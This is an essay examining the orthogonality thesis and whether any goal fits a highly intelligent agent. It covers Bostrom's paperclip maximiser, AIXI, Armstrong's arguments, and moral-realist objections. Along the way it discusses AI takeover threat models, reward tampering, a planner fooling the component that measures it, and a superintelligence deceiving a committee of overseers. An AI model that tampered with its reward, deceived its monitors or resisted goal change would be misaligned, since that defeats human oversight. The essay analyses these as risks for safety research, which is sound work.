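# Whether an artificial agent can have any goal, and which goals are compatible with human society

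## What it means to say that an artificial agent's goals are arbitrary

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence does not determine what the agent wants. Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and it has become a premise of the standard argument that very capable AI systems could endanger humanity. If it is true, a machine could out-think every human scientist and still care about nothing that people would recognise as good. Such a machine would not necessarily harm people, because only some strange goals would lead it to do so. Showing that these goals are possible does not show which of them are dangerous.

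People use "arbitrary" to make at least four different claims about an artificial agent's goals, and telling them apart requires some definitions.

### The terms

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) roughly describes an artificial agent as a system that has goals in the external world, has beliefs about that world, and acts in whatever ways it believes will best achieve its goals. A person is an agent in the same sense when she walks to the bakery because she wants bread and thinks the shop is open. A large language model on its own fits this description poorly, but a "language agent" built around one fits it better. A person states an objective in ordinary words, the model draws up a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and feeds the results back to the model.

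A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps with something else. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the difference with milk. Most people fetch milk from the refrigerator to drink it, so the fetching is instrumental. A very odd person might want to fetch milk for its own sake, and would find it about as easy.

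An agent's motivational system is whatever in it determines what it pursues. In a dieter, that includes hunger, habit and a resolution to eat less. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) contrasted these competing human drives with a machine built around one explicit top goal, and remarked that people may have no top goal. A motivational system could also be a reward signal or a set of dispositions acquired in training.

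Goal structure is the form of a goal as distinct from its content. It includes whether limited resources can satisfy the goal, how far into the future the goal extends, and what constraints it includes. "Earn this month's rent without borrowing" and "earn as much as possible, for ever" are both about money, but agents pursuing them would affect the people around them very differently. A goal that seems modest in form can still lead an agent to gather resources without limit. In a footnote to the 2012 paper, Bostrom imagines an agent that wants just 32 paperclips. If it maximises expected utility and has nothing better to do and no disadvantage to acting, it would keep gathering resources to recheck its count, because each check makes success slightly more certain.

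In this debate, intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, whatever the ends are. A strong chess player can use the same skill to beat a rival or to lose convincingly to a child. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, point out that this usage fits a definition that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter distilled from more than 70 others: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition leaves out wisdom, which some critics of the thesis think is a mistake.

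The last term is the utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Decision theorists combine these numbers with probabilities to rank the acts open to an agent. The expected utility of an act A is the sum, over all possible outcomes o, of the probability of the outcome given the act times its utility:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. She assigns a utility of 5 to being dry but burdened, 0 to being wet, and 10 to being dry with her hands free. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. Suppose the three utilities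 are instead 4, 2 and 8. She still ranks the outcomes in the same order, and the probability of rain is the same. But taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home.

That calculation has two separate inputs, the walker's probabilities and her utilities. A more intelligent walker would have better probabilities and would think of more acts to compare, such as taking a taxi, but neither improvement would determine her utilities. If every utility in the first version had the opposite sign, the same walker with the same forecast would want to get soaked. The rule would then favour leaving the umbrella at home, because that has an expected utility of −4 and taking it has −5. Tarsney makes the general point that maximising expected utility is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes.

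The formula has two separate inputs, which suggests but does not prove that every real mind has two separate parts. Critics also dispute the rule as an account of rational choice. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the encyclopedia's companion entry on rival theories, lists problems with infinite values, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

### Bostrom's wording and its debt to Hume

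Bostrom's thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that an agent's position on one axis does not fix its position on the other.

The "more or less" covers some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. An intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could modify itself, might not stay intelligent for long. The picture of two axes is also loose because, as Müller and Cannon observe, it is doubtful that either goals or intelligence can be placed on a single line. These points do not weaken the main idea much.

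The idea goes back at least to David Hume, who argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*, that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. He uses arithmetic to find the sum he needs, but the calculation alone would not move him to act if he did not care about the result. Hume called reason "the slave of the passions". He allowed that a desire can be unreasonable in a loose sense, when it rests on a false belief or when the person chooses means that will not work. Otherwise, he thought it was not contrary to reason even to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger.

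One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to hold certain beliefs about what is good, and that those beliefs would move it to act. The objection fails if Hume was right that a belief can't motivate an agent without a desire. Many philosophers dispute Hume's theory of motivation, however, and Bostrom doesn't rely on it alone. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. It might also work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing much like human beliefs and desires. Bostrom also frames the thesis in terms of intelligence and avoids "rationality", because some philosophers use that word in a sense that makes certain preferences irrational however well the agent plans. The thesis could therefore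 be true even if moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, is also true.

### The paperclip maximiser

The standard example comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper. He imagines a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. He describes this goal as "something completely arbitrary", and the superintelligence would resist any attempt to change it. Later he supposes that a well-meaning team gives a machine this goal by mistake, and the machine converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

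The example of a paperclip-making AI separates intelligence from good aims more clearly than a machine that wants knowledge would, because nobody thinks great intelligence naturally leads to valuing paperclips. It is not a prediction that anyone will build such an AI. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article whose principal named editor is Eliezer Yudkowsky, states that the thesis is about which designs are possible, not whether a human researcher would want to build a paperclip-making AI or a kind one.

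Critics often attack the example as though it were a prediction. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), for instance, dismisses such scenarios as "highly unrealistic" because they assume that intelligence and values are completely separate, when in living things the two evolved together and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. The scenarios may well be unlikely for this reason, but this is a weaker argument against the thesis itself. Animals' intelligence evolved because it helped them survive, which shows that intelligence can come with particular values, and perhaps that it usually does. To refute the thesis, the argument would have to show that intelligence could not come with any other values.

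### Four claims under one word

In its weakest sense, "the agent's goals are arbitrary" means that an agent with any given goal is possible. This is Bostrom's thesis. It is an existence claim about the whole range of designs, so a single design that cannot have a given goal does not refute it. Yudkowsky gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent whose formula only lets it care about direct functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Nobody could easily rework AIXI-tl to want large diamonds out in the world, but some other design might want them. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis and sets out to establish the existence claim first.

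The strong orthogonality thesis claims that an agent with a given goal is not only possible but also no harder to make than the difficulty of the goal itself implies, or, as Yudkowsky puts it, "the agent is as tractable as the goal". On this view, a brilliant paperclip maximiser would not need an elaborate blind spot that kept it from noticing how pointless paperclips are and perhaps made it less brilliant.

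His test for the difficulty of a goal is to imagine that aliens offer people enormous wealth for achieving it. If the aliens paid for each paperclip, people could easily work out how to make a great many, and they would still remember to eat, do research and maintain the factories. So, on the strong thesis, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could plan at least as well. If the aliens paid for putting a number of apples on a table that was both even and odd, neither people nor any other agent could succeed. "Harder to make" here refers to the thinking the agent has to do. Whether human engineers know how to give a machine a chosen goal is a separate question, and Bostrom notes that his own thesis does not imply that they would find it easy.

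The strong thesis is much easier to doubt than the weak one. In the comments on the Arbital article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called Yudkowsky's 99% confidence far too high. He suggested, among other things, that a system's medium-scale behaviour might have to reflect its goals, so that an agent with complicated goals would do at least slightly more work than one with simple goals. He thought this was more likely to hinder an agent with human values than one that wants paperclips, so a failure of the strong thesis might be bad, though not necessarily very bad. In a toy race between two projects whose productivity varies randomly by about a factor of two, he estimated that a 5% handicap would lower the slower project's chance of winning only from 50% to about 48%.

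A third claim is that training is equally likely to produce any goal. Neither thesis includes this claim. A keyboard can produce any string of letters, but people rarely type random ones. Which goals turn up in practice depends on how developers build and train their systems. Some of the confusion may come from formal work in which researchers draw utility functions at random. Tarsney does this, with a distribution that stays the same however one swaps utilities between outcomes, but he is explicit that the symmetry represents ignorance about an agent's goals. It is not a model of what training produces. Bostrom did suggest that a machine caring only about the decimals of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one with humane values. That is a guess about engineering, and it could be wrong even if the orthogonality thesis is true.

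Finally, "arbitrary" can mean that no goal is better justified than any other. Müller and Cannon come close to this when they describe Bostrom's view as one on which "any goal is as good as any other". This is harmless if they mean that any goal is equally open to an intelligent agent, but the thesis does not imply that all goals are equally good. An embezzler's skill does not make embezzling as good as honest bookkeeping. Yudkowsky explicitly states that the thesis is descriptive and does not commit anyone to moral relativism.

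### From a possible goal to a conflict with people

Suppose the orthogonality thesis is simply true. What follows for human beings? By itself, very little. An agent whose only goal was to finish one crossword and then switch itself off would be alien enough, and no threat to anybody. The worry concerns coexistence, a lasting state in which people keep their lives, the resources they need and a say over their own affairs alongside the agent. To conclude that an agent would put an end to coexistence in pursuit of its goal, one needs at least five more premises:

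1. Some real process of design or training gives an agent a goal of the dangerous sort.
2. The goal lasts while the agent learns, and while it or its makers modify it.
3. The goal gives the agent reasons to take things that people need.
4. The agent has the power to take them.
5. No bargain, threat or institution makes it better for the agent to hold back.

Published versions of the argument tend to be shorter. Müller and Cannon reconstruct it with two premises: the orthogonality thesis, and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Tarsney's version has more steps. He begins with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. He adds that developers would find it hard to be confident before deployment that they had trained such tendencies out. His last premise is that a superhuman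 agent that values power would be catastrophically dangerous. He defends only part of the first step and says he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

Showing that some conceivable agent could not live with people only requires that all five premises could be true together. Predicting this of agents that companies will actually build requires estimating the probability of each premise given the ones before it, then multiplying. If each of these probabilities were 80%, the probability that all five premises are true would be about 33%. That would still be alarming, but it is much lower than the near-certainty that people sometimes read into the word "orthogonality".

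Bostrom argued in 2003 that an agent with a clear top goal will generally not choose to replace it, since doing so would make the present goal less likely to be achieved. He meant this as reassurance that a machine that starts out friendly has reason to stay friendly, but a machine whose top goal is to make paperclips has the same reason to keep that goal.

Müller and Cannon raise a logical objection to the fear that people will lose control of artificial agents. They argue that this fear assumes general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them, while the orthogonality thesis holds only for the narrower skill of finding means to given ends. If so, the argument uses "intelligence" in two different senses. One could avoid this problem by dropping the word and asking whether an agent that was only very good at finding means to given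 ends could overpower people. Müller and Cannon doubt it, and point to programs that are superhuman at chess or Go but can do nothing else. But the language agents Tarsney describes are not narrow in this way, so the comparison is weaker than it seems.

The premise about bargains gets the least attention in these papers. Bostrom concedes that promoting human welfare might, for a time, be a machine's best way of pursuing a useless final goal. He also grants that rivals of similar power would complicate an agent's reasons for grabbing resources. But he worries that cooperation could end when circumstances change. An agent that cares only about the decimals of pi will cooperate while that yields more decimals, but it has no reason to keep its side of the bargain once it expects more of them from a world without people.

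## The argument that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal

The main reason to believe the orthogonality thesis is that a method for finding good plans works with whatever measure of "good" someone gives it. Bostrom states this reason in a single sentence. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the thesis at much greater length, and tries to extend the idea from ideal agents, which are impossible to build, to superhuman systems that people might build.

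### One forecast and two rankings

A simple planner thinks of possible actions, forecasts the results of each, and picks the action whose results score highest. It needs a goal only for the scoring. Suppose a city owns a disused steelworks and uses a planning program to compare three uses for it. The program forecasts a year's output:

| Plan | Paperclips | Hospital beds |
|---|---|---|
| Wire mill | 900 million | 0 |
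| Half of each | 400 million | 1,200 |
| Bed factory | 0 | 3,000 |

A program that forecasts the results of different plans will recommend a wire mill if it ranks the plans by paperclips produced, or a bed factory if it ranks them by hospital beds. Changing the ranking doesn't require changing any of the forecasts.

Suppose a better version of the program predicts that a full-sized bed factory would overload the local power supply and produce only 1,000 beds. Ranking by beds now favours half of each, while ranking by paperclips still favours the wire mill. As in the umbrella example, the better forecast doesn't determine the ranking.

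Yudkowsky defended this claim in a comment on Armstrong's blog post *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence* (2012). He argued that anyone who thinks a superintelligence could have only one goal must believe it is "mysteriously impossible" to build a system that generates actions, predicts their consequences and chooses among the actions according to any other goal.

Changing a planner's goal does not impair its planning the way changing its arithmetic would. Arbital considers the objection that similar arguments would show that a brilliant mind could believe that 2 + 2 = 5, since the range of possible minds is enormous and an engineer could presumably alter whichever part does the arithmetic. But a planner with bad arithmetic would order the wrong amount of steel, and its plans would go wrong whatever they were for, while one that prefers paperclips to beds would still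 order the right amount. Another commenter on Armstrong's post gave the example of software that lets a robot map a building and find its own position, which works as well for a search-and-rescue robot as for one that hunts people down.

### Ideal agents

Real planners can't list every possible action and forecast every result. Armstrong therefore begins with agents that have unlimited computing power and asks only whether any goal is possible for them.

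His main example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI acts, observes what happens, and receives a reward, which in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) is simply a real number. It starts out knowing nothing about how its world works, so it treats every computer program that could have produced its observations so far as a hypothesis about the world. In simplified form, it chooses the policy

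$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, R_q(\pi)$$

Here π is a policy, a rule for what to do after any possible series of observations. Each q is one of the programs, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, and R_q(π) is the total reward the agent would collect by following π if q were running the world. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.

Suppose only two programs fit AIXI's observations so far, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one has four times the weight. Pulling the left lever would earn 2 if the shorter program is correct and 0 if the longer one is. Pulling the right lever would earn 1 in the first case and 10 in the second. The left lever scores 4 × 2 + 0 = 8 and the right lever scores 4 × 1 + 10 = 14, so AIXI pulls the right lever.

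The formula is the same whatever earns the reward. Engineers could connect the reward to a paperclip counter or to a count of hospital beds, and Armstrong concludes that such an agent could have any goal that can be measured.

Armstrong describes AIXI as the best possible agent at reaching its goals, up to a finite constant, but the mathematics supports a weaker claim. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI earns the highest expected reward on average over all computable environments and reward rules, weighted towards simple ones, so another agent could do better in a particular environment. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an exposition of AIXI that Armstrong relies on, proves that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Neither result guarantees that AIXI would be very good at making paperclips. AIXI also has to learn from experience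 what earns its reward, and because it gives complicated rules little weight at first, it might take much longer to learn a complicated goal than a simple one.

Maximizing a reward can also differ from pursuing the goal it is meant to measure. An AIXI agent rewarded by a paperclip counter would tamper with the counter if that produced more reward than making paperclips. Armstrong sets problems of measurement aside in a footnote. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) partly addresses this problem by extending AIXI from rewards to a general class of utility functions. However, these functions still apply to the agent's history of actions and observations, so a false observation of paperclips could score as well as a true one.

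No computer could run AIXI. Armstrong mentions approximations that a computer could run in principle, though a commenter on his draft doubted that they would be intelligent even with unlimited resources. To extend the argument from ideal agents to physical ones, Armstrong imagines giving an agent like AIXI the goal G and asking it to design an AI that could exist in the real world and would achieve G. If it succeeded, that would show that an AI with that goal is physically possible.

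The weak point of the argument is its assumption that an efficient agent with goal G is possible. An ideal designer would find the best physically possible agent with that goal, but even that agent might not be very good at achieving it. Armstrong supports the assumption by arguing that a sceptic would have to believe, for some goal G, that no training regime or evolutionary pressure could ever produce an efficient agent with that goal. The sceptic would also have to believe that a human society with a million years, huge resources and every incentive would fail to design one, and that such a society couldn't even pursue G itself, although a society is already a fairly intelligent system.

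A commenter on the draft thought the examples about societies worked against the argument, because people would accept very few goals as long-term goals for their society. The published paper answers this, at least for the task of designing an agent, with a thought experiment. A powerful and truthful being threatens to destroy everyone unless they design an agent with a given goal, and promises that nobody will ever run it. People would then try hard to design the agent, whatever they thought of the goal. It is hard to believe that they would be bound to fail if the goal were making paperclips, but this does not prove that they could succeed.

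### Human-level systems

Armstrong next asks whether people who knew how to build an AI of roughly human ability could give it any goal. They could do so easily if its program contained an explicit utility function, because they could simply replace that function. But neural networks and humans have no such separate component, so he looks for methods that would work without one.

One method is to copy goals from people. A faithful digital copy of someone's brain would have that person's goals, so any goal a human has ever had is a possible goal for an AI. Armstrong's examples range from saints to serial killers. Developers could make a copied goal more extreme, for example by rewarding the saint for increasingly saintly behaviour. More speculatively, they could copy a charity worker who is obsessed with saving lives in poor countries but doesn't want to meet the people she saves, and replace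 "saving lives" with "making paperclips". A commenter objected that some of the examples are not final goals, since some serial killers hate their compulsion. Armstrong replied that he was making an existence argument, so he doesn't need every killer to be an example.

People's instrumental goals are far more varied than their final ones. A man with a gun to his head may put great effort into almost any task the gunman sets him, and the gun doesn't make him less intelligent. Armstrong proposes building the gunman and the victim into one system. One component, which can be quite stupid, measures progress towards the goal G and punishes or erases the second component if progress is poor. The second is a capable planner whose overriding goal is to survive.

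Armstrong uses a loose test for having a goal. If a system ends up making ice cream from very different starting positions, then ice cream is among its goals. By that test, the whole system has goal G as long as the planner can't cheat. The planner itself, however, pursues G only to survive, and would have a reason to fool the measuring component if it could. Armstrong adds that a planner at all like a human would soon come to want G for its own sake, as some hostages come to side with their captors. That may be right, but it wouldn't apply to planners of other kinds.

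Developers could also combine two agents with different goals in one program, where they could negotiate a joint goal. An "anti-agent" could have the sole aim of thwarting somebody else's plans. Random changes to a program would give it new goals but probably make it less intelligent. Further training might restore the intelligence while undoing only part of the change in goals.

Armstrong concludes that such methods could "nearly certainly" produce a human-level AI with any goal people can understand. This seems too confident for methods he only sketches. Still, the brain-copying argument is strong if such copies are possible, and it already covers a very wide range of goals.

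### Incompleteness, convergence and the oracle

Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable for superhuman systems, because the process people use to create them, such as directed evolution or repeated self-improvement, might not be able to produce every goal. He describes two ways the thesis could fail. Incompleteness means that no human-designed superintelligence could have goals from certain large categories. Convergence means that every human-designed superintelligence would have a goal from a set smaller than the range of goals people have now.

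If a highly intelligent agent couldn't have certain goals, the thesis would be false, but that wouldn't necessarily be reassuring. Arbital reports that Paul Christiano gives some weight to the possibility that only certain goals can remain stable in powerful systems, perhaps because training can properly check only goals about an agent's own sense data. Goals that are friendly to humans might then be impossible. If highly intelligent agents instead converged on moral goals, superintelligence would be much safer.

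Armstrong argues against convergence, the claim that machines would all end up with the same few goals, on the grounds that designers have reason to prevent it. They will achieve less of what they want if their machine ends up with a different goal, so if they suspect that machines drift towards one, they will do everything they can to stop it. Convergence requires nearly all such attempts to fail, even when the designers know what to look out for. And if designers do miss their target, their mistakes might just as easily produce a wider range of goals. Armstrong grants that these arguments are weaker against incompleteness.

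In a 2012 post, Armstrong concluded that if every superintelligence were bound to converge on the true morality, its makers could not control it. A commenter pointed out that many believers in convergence would be happy with this, because they would approve of whatever the machine did. Armstrong replied that the argument was useful against philosophers who believe in moral truth but doubt that AI could be very powerful, though it has little force against anyone else.

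His most interesting argument involves an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers people's questions about the world. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that people could build an oracle.
2. They connect it to an AI of ordinary human ability that has goal G.
3. This AI asks the oracle what would happen if it took each of the actions it is considering.
4. It takes the action that best achieves G.
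5. The combined system is then a superintelligent agent with goal G.

If no superintelligence could have goal G, nobody could build an oracle. The argument works very well in chess. A beginner usually has a few dozen legal moves. If he could ask an oracle whether each one led to a winning position, he would never throw away a won game.

But usually the hard part is thinking of the right action. If instructions to a city government are 100 words long and use a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are about 10^430 possible instructions, including nonsensical ones. An agent of ordinary ability would never think to ask about most of the good ones. It could get around this by asking the oracle, for each possible first word, how many hospital beds the best instruction beginning with that word would produce. It would choose the best first word, then repeat the process for each later word, finishing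 after about two million questions. To answer them, however, the oracle would have to search for the best ways to get hospital beds. The argument would therefore assume that a superintelligence could search on behalf of any goal, which is what it was supposed to show.

By defining an oracle as something that answers accurately, Armstrong also makes the large assumption that its answers don't depend on what the questioner will do with them. But if all superintelligences converged on moral goals, one of them might refuse to help an agent that wanted to turn hospitals into paperclips. The best reply is that an oracle might not be an agent at all. A weather forecast, for example, is equally accurate whoever uses it. Armstrong adds that any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of actions and choose between them, and he thinks it would be strange for it to lose this general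 skill whenever its goal changed.

Wei Dai, another commenter on the 2012 post, described how that could happen in practice. He suggested that the only workable way to build a superintelligence might be to evolve one, or to copy the cleverest humans and let them modify themselves, and that attempts to build oracles might fail until a superintelligence already exists. The oracle argument would then be useless to the people building the first one. Armstrong can reply that this limits what people can build, not what could exist. That reply saves the thesis but makes it less important in practice.

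Armstrong also suggests methods that don't need an oracle. A large committee of human-level AIs dedicated to G could check everything a superintelligence did, which would work unless the superintelligence could trick them all. Or people could promise a benevolent superintelligence some great reward for working towards G for one day, switch it off that evening, and start a fresh copy in the morning. These methods might get a superintelligence to work towards G, but it wouldn't want G for its own sake, so they are only weak evidence that a superintelligence could have G as its final goal.

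### Goals that do not fit

Bostrom and Armstrong both accept that some goals are incompatible with high intelligence, and Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally. Some of his exceptions concern the agent's own intelligence. Besides the agent that wants to be stupid, he describes one that wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient, and another that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it could become. A Gödel statement is a sentence that a given formal system cannot prove if the system is consistent, so the agent could not prove it after becoming that being.

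The other exceptions are goals too complicated to store or check. An agent couldn't function if a description of its goal took up five planets' worth of material, or if it needed twenty years to look up its goal. An agent could still have an impossible goal. For example, it could want to disprove a basic law of logic and work at it very cleverly, though it would never succeed.

A commenter on Armstrong's draft pointed out that the exception for complexity excludes more goals than it seems to. If a goal is any ranking of an infinite number of possible worlds, there are uncountably many goals but only countably many finite descriptions. In this mathematical sense, an agent could have almost none of the possible goals. The commenter suggested the more modest claim that if an agent with goal G is possible, then so is a much more intelligent agent with goal G. This claim supports most of the conclusions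 that people want to draw from the thesis.

### Whether goals and planning come apart

The steelworks example kept the forecasts and the ranking separate. In a real agent they would affect each other, because the agent has limited time to think and must choose what to think about. A planner that cared only about paperclips would not spend time forecasting hospital beds, and after some years it would know a lot about wire but little about nursing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* calls evolved intelligence "inherently value-laden" for a similar reason.

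The online post *orthogonality is expensive* summarises an argument that full generality is too inefficient to be the normal case. A system that repeatedly deals with the same kinds of problem can save effort by specialising in them, and a system that is ready for any goal loses that advantage. If so, goals and intelligence would be completely independent only at one end of a range of possible designs, and most real systems would lie elsewhere in that range.

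This is a good objection to the idea that engineers could take any intelligent system and swap its goal. It also weakens the charity-worker example and the oracle argument, both of which rely on joining a goal to planning abilities that developed without it. But the thesis is only that some design exists for each goal, and in that design the goal and the planning can be mixed together to any degree. The paperclip planner that knows nothing about nursing is still very good at making paperclips, and if it needed to know about nursing to make more of them, it could learn.

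Christiano raises a more worrying objection in the comments on the Arbital article. He thinks the only robust argument for the thesis concerns agents with unlimited computing power, and that this argument doesn't show that agents with different goals could be equally efficient. The Arbital article replies by asking why engineers should be able to find efficient versions of these ideal agents for kind goals but not for making paperclips. The question is fair, but it doesn't show that agents with either goal would be equally efficient. According to Arbital, as of early 2017 the most advanced designs for agents that could reason about themselves and keep a chosen goal still needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered.

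### Whether the result is too weak to matter

The forum post *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* accepts that almost any goal is possible in theory but argues that this has almost no practical relevance. It complains that people argue that an unfriendly AI is possible and then talk as if they had shown that one is likely, or even almost certain. It partly blames Armstrong's statement that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals, which readers could easily take to mean that every goal is about equally likely. The post also objects that he spends most of his effort arguing against convergence, an unusually strong claim, since superintelligences could differ in their goals and still mostly want similar things, as people do.

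The post reports two small polls on how readers understood the thesis. In one, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In the other, which used different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The samples are tiny, and a comment beneath the second poll may have influenced the votes, but the results suggest that the wording matters a lot.

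A sceptic in the comments on the Arbital article made a related complaint, that the thesis is either true but useless or useful but implausible. He compared the argument from the vast number of possible minds to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers. A theorem rules out any such number, and undiscovered theorems might similarly restrict the goals of very intelligent agents. Yudkowsky agreed that the number of possible minds doesn't settle the question, and said that his case rests more on the later arguments, such as those about how agents would preserve their goals.

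I think the best reply to the charge of weakness is that a weak result is enough to refute the strong claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically be good. Some people believe this claim and would therefore not bother to check whether a machine is good. Armstrong says his argument matters to AI designers mainly as a warning that they can't rely on intelligence to make a machine good. When a commenter told him that a typical AI researcher would agree and then add "but my approach will probably lead to a benevolent AI", he answered that the paper was only a first step, meant more for philosophers. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a blog post that takes the philosophical objections seriously, concludes that people should proceed as if the thesis were true because so much is at stake. That is a sensible reason for caution, but it doesn't establish how much caution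 is needed.

An existence proof doesn't show how rare the dangerous designs are, how much they would cost, or whether any method developers use would lead to one. It supports the possibility of a kind superintelligence equally well. Another comment on Armstrong's draft describes how the thesis could be true but matter very little. Agents with bad goals might be possible but unstable, so that any small drift in their goals carries them towards good ones. Dangerous machines would then appear only when somebody worked hard to make them, never through carelessness. Armstrong didn't try to rule this out in the discussion, and said he would address such arguments once the foundations were in place.

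## Whether reasoning alone would lead an agent to moral goals

Bad goals could prove unstable if an agent's goals improve as it thinks about them, until a sufficiently intelligent agent wants only what is morally good. Müller and Cannon attribute a similar view to Immanuel Kant, who held that more rational beings both understand better what is moral and have a stronger motive to do it. Armstrong replies to convergence that designers would work hard to prevent it. This reply has less force here, because the designers would have to stop their own machine from reasoning well.

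The argument needs four premises:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent will discover them.
3. An agent that grasps a moral truth will have some motive to act on it.
4. That motive will be strong enough to override the agent's other goals.

Suppose a machine that wants only paperclips is considering whether to demolish a hospital for its steel. If the premises are true, demolishing the hospital is wrong whatever anyone thinks, and the machine will work this out. It will then have some desire to leave the hospital standing, and this desire will be stronger than its desire for the steel. If any premise is false, the machine might demolish the hospital.

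The first premise is moral realism. The third is a form of moral internalism, the view that moral belief motivates by itself. An internalist thinks that if a woman has no inclination at all to repay a loan, she doesn't believe that she ought to repay it. Externalists think she could sincerely believe it and not care, because acting on the belief also takes a desire to do what is right.

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65% of those who work on the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the same people answered both questions, the share who favour both views could be anywhere from 6% to 41%. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would put the share towards the lower end of that range.

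Even someone who holds both views can reject the fourth premise. A man who believes he ought to give his savings to charity may feel some pull towards doing so and still spend them on a boat. Many internalists accept that other desires can outweigh a moral motive. The combination is demanding, and the mathematician Olle Häggström calls it the "Moral Realism Tall Order" in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He doubts it but doesn't rule it out.

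### Irrational without being unintelligent

Bostrom has another reason for thinking the orthogonality thesis is compatible with moral realism. Even if everyone who understood the moral facts would act on them, an agent might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty is needed to understand them. It would not be fully rational, but it would still be very good at achieving its goals.

He supports this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares equally about the quality of his experiences on every future day except Tuesdays. On a Tuesday, he minds pain as much as anyone does. But he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, so he would rather face agony then than the mildest pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs about the calendar or about how much the pain will hurt.

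Suppose a man doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. On Monday he must choose between an operation on Tuesday that will cause 9 units of pain and one on Wednesday that will cause 2. He counts the Tuesday pain as 0, so he books Tuesday. If he is clever, he will also foresee that he will want to postpone on Tuesday morning, and he might pay a large deposit that he would lose by cancelling. A less intelligent man with the same indifference might forget to pay a deposit and end up with the milder operation.

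Parfit thought this indifference was irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because his argument only requires the man to be intelligent, and the man plainly is.

Some moral realists draw the opposite conclusion. They expect a mind that could master calculus and work out what is possible to notice that the day of the week doesn't affect how bad a pain is. A few clever people reject the theory of evolution, but these realists argue that nobody would expect a superintelligence to do so, and they see no reason to expect a similar gap in its understanding of morality.

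Most gaps in an agent's understanding would cause it to make mistakes, as bad arithmetic does. A planner that is wrong about evolution, for example, will be surprised when bacteria become resistant to a drug. The man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays, however, predicts everything correctly, and his preferences do not contradict each other on any one day. If reasoning works by removing contradictions and failed predictions, it may have nothing to correct in him. A realist has to say that reasoning can also reveal directly that some things are worth wanting. Many philosophers believe this, but it is a further claim about reasoning that skill at planning doesn't establish.

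### From needing freedom to respecting it

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from something every agent already accepts. His argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) is attractive here because it only requires an agent to want something and avoid contradicting itself. The agent doesn't have to detect moral facts or start out with any concern for others.

Gewirth starts from the observation that anyone who acts for a purpose regards that purpose as good, at least in the minimal sense of being worth pursuing. Even a burglar does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out the rest from the agent's own point of view:

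1. My freedom and well-being are necessary goods, because I can't achieve my purposes without them.
2. I must have freedom and well-being.
3. Other people should not interfere with my having them.
4. I therefore have a right to them.
5. I claim this right simply because I am an agent with purposes, so I must accept that all agents have the same right.

"Freedom" here means control over one's own behaviour through informed and unforced choice. "Well-being" covers whatever an agent needs to act successfully, from life and health to education and wealth. For a paperclip machine, it would presumably include electricity and working hardware. Gewirth concludes that every agent should respect the freedom and well-being of those its actions affect as well as its own, which he calls the Principle of Generic Consistency. He argues only that every rational agent must believe this principle, but that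 would be enough to make them follow it if rational agents acted on their beliefs.

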